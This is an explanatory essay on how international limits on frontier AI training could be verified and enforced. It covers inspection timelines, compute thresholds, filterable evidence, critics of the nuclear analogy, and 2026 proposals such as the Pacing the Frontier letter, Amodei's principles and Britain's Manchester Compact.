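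Inspectors would also have little time. The IAEA aims to notice within a month if a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could in principle finish a training run of 10^24 operations in about three hours, and someone could then copy the model in seconds. A limit of 10^26 would give inspectors about twelve days. Daley therefore wants checks that operate during training, and penalties agreed beforehand, such as tougher inspections or the loss of access to the other country's market. Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty would have to control everyone who uses it, and Scher and colleagues warn that this would take far more intrusive checks.

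Any fixed limit on training becomes weaker each year as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third every year. If that continued, the number of chips that anyone could keep without monitoring would have to fall from 16 to one within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed about sevenfold by itself. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea.

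Models can also improve after training. A reasoning model does better when it uses more computing power on each question, so it can gain abilities without a new training run that inspectors could detect. Daley concludes that the size of a training run is a useful warning sign for now but will not remain one, and that the parties would have to keep changing what they monitor.

### Separating the signal from the secrets

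Daley mainly argues that the usual problems of verification make one another worse in the case of AI. The first of his three warnings is Coe and Vaynman's point that enough access to prove compliance also exposes secrets.

His second warning is that better monitoring can also make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports on when chips were busy could reveal the pattern of a company's experiments, especially if an AI system combined them with hiring records and satellite pictures. A government deciding what to share would also have to consider what a rival could learn from the data with the AI available five years later.

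Third, deciding how much verification is enough is a political judgment that no instrument can make. Daley argues this from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, and adds that opponents of a treaty can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying.

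The talks on inspecting biological laboratories ended in 2001 with the same problem unresolved. Visits thorough enough to catch cheating would have revealed more of what the United States wanted to protect.

To slow this cycle, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. Evidence of a country's compliance must be separable from everything else, and the country must be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. New START used a simple filter, a cover that let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. In a data centre, the equivalent might be a device that reports only whether a run stayed below the limit.

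Covers are easy to understand, whereas such a device could leak information in ways nobody anticipated. Daley wants technical experts to test what inspectors could infer by combining many answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but he calls it conjecture whether a whole system would withstand a hostile state. He also wants experts to test claims about possible evasion before negotiating positions harden, and to keep the details secret to avoid publishing a guide to cheating. He thinks this work would have to move in much shorter rounds than the two decades scientists spent on detecting nuclear tests.

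### Is there anything to inspect?

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, doubts that limits on AI development could be checked. Koonin (2026) writes in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, that there can be no "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and weigh uranium, but a model is a file, the methods for training one are public, and a rented cluster training a model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. He thinks that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined developer.

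Koonin's objection is wrong about the largest training runs today, which need thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could examine the customer records and bills of companies that rent out these chips. The United States already requires licences for some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The objection is stronger for smaller models, and it would extend to more powerful ones if training needed less computation. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 4 × 10^23 in five years.

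Koonin also argues that countries keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. He thinks open societies would visibly obey a limit, while authoritarian governments could secretly ignore it. That is a good reason not to sign an unverified pledge, but verification is meant to make secret violations harder. His third argument is that almost nobody loses anything useful when a government gives up nuclear weapons, while doctors, farmers and programmers would all miss out on better AI. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's models and could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars. That wouldn't satisfy someone waiting for a medicine that only a stronger model could help find.

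Koonin would instead have American companies keep detailed safety records for a government body to read, and would seek narrow agreements against, for example, using AI to design biological weapons. Few people defend such uses, so a ban on them would be easier to accept. But it would be harder to check than a limit on training, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and Koonin himself says that it leaves no trace outsiders could observe. Niall Ferguson, a historian at the same institution, draws the opposite conclusion from the history of arms control, that the United States and China should negotiate limits.

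The disagreement is partly about whether nuclear history is a useful guide. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it. Critics object that AI is fast-changing software developed by private companies, that it has uses throughout the economy, and that governments don't agree on its dangers as they did on those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz answers that researchers mostly use the comparison to describe rivalry and deterrence and to identify policies that would fail for AI, rather than as a template.

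Supporters of inspection compare chips with uranium, since both are physical goods that few suppliers can make. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that focusing on chips could make checking limits on AI no harder than problems negotiators had already handled in nuclear treaties. Other researchers in Hatz's review accept the comparison but point out that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that publishing a trained model for anyone to copy has no nuclear equivalent.

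The 1946 American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work may be more instructive than the IAEA. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would preserve America's lead. China could see a freeze on AI training the same way, although the draft treaty would also stop the United States from extending its lead.

### When the limits would end

China might also want to know how long a freeze would last. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines agreements including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, New START's predecessor and the Paris climate agreement, and finds that none specifies what would have to be achieved for it to end. Most only specify how a member may leave.

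The lack of a definition of success matters more for AI because the limit would block things that people want. Without a definition, a developer can claim that the danger has passed while a cautious government disagrees. Every definition has drawbacks. An absence of accidents is easy to observe, but it is little evidence about stronger models that nobody has built yet, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might not accept its verdict.

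Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest projects have taken to build a large data centre. This provision is meant to let members respond if an outsider starts catching up.

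Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date would let companies spend the five years preparing for a burst of training when the limit lapses. Inspectors would then have to watch the preparations too. The short notice period also weakens the agreement, because a member could build a data centre within the rules for smaller jobs, announce that it was leaving, and be ready to train on the day it left.

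### The proposals of 2026

In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", signed in late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. The signers argued that no company or country could slow things down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' leaders as stuck in the same position.

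The letter asks for the means to disclose or limit AI development later, but does neither itself. According to Fortune (2026), the letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI development. Twenty months earlier, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most verification methods needed years of research and that some of this work had to start early.

The US government has held back AI models without a treaty. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar abilities. These measures limited the release of models, and the government imposed them on companies under its jurisdiction.

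Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed both disclosure and limits. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November, he proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Three would produce information: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside the companies. The other two, speed limits on AI that improves itself and a slower pace for the whole frontier, would restrict development. They include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next.

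The embedded evaluators could check whether a company had kept to the wait if they had access to its logs, as METR's staff had access to internal data at Anthropic. Counting chips would not show this, because the rule concerns what a model is doing inside the company. A Chinese company would not have to wait. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, so about three such waits could use it up if each delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese developers kept their pace. Chinese developers might slow down too, since they learn partly from American models.

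Amodei's September plan dealt with China separately, through continued export controls and talks on safety. He has praised the White House for steps towards a hotline for the US and China to report incidents to each other. The hotline would be disclosure alone, because neither country would have to let the other check its reports.

The reception in Washington has been mixed. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) calls the reception chilly outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders want a bill, though the White House may resist.

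On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good.

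The compact would therefore add outside checks to disclosure, but it does not yet limit training. Its first aim could become a limit if governments agreed that nobody may build a system that people can't stop. They would then need a way to test whether people can stop a given system. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
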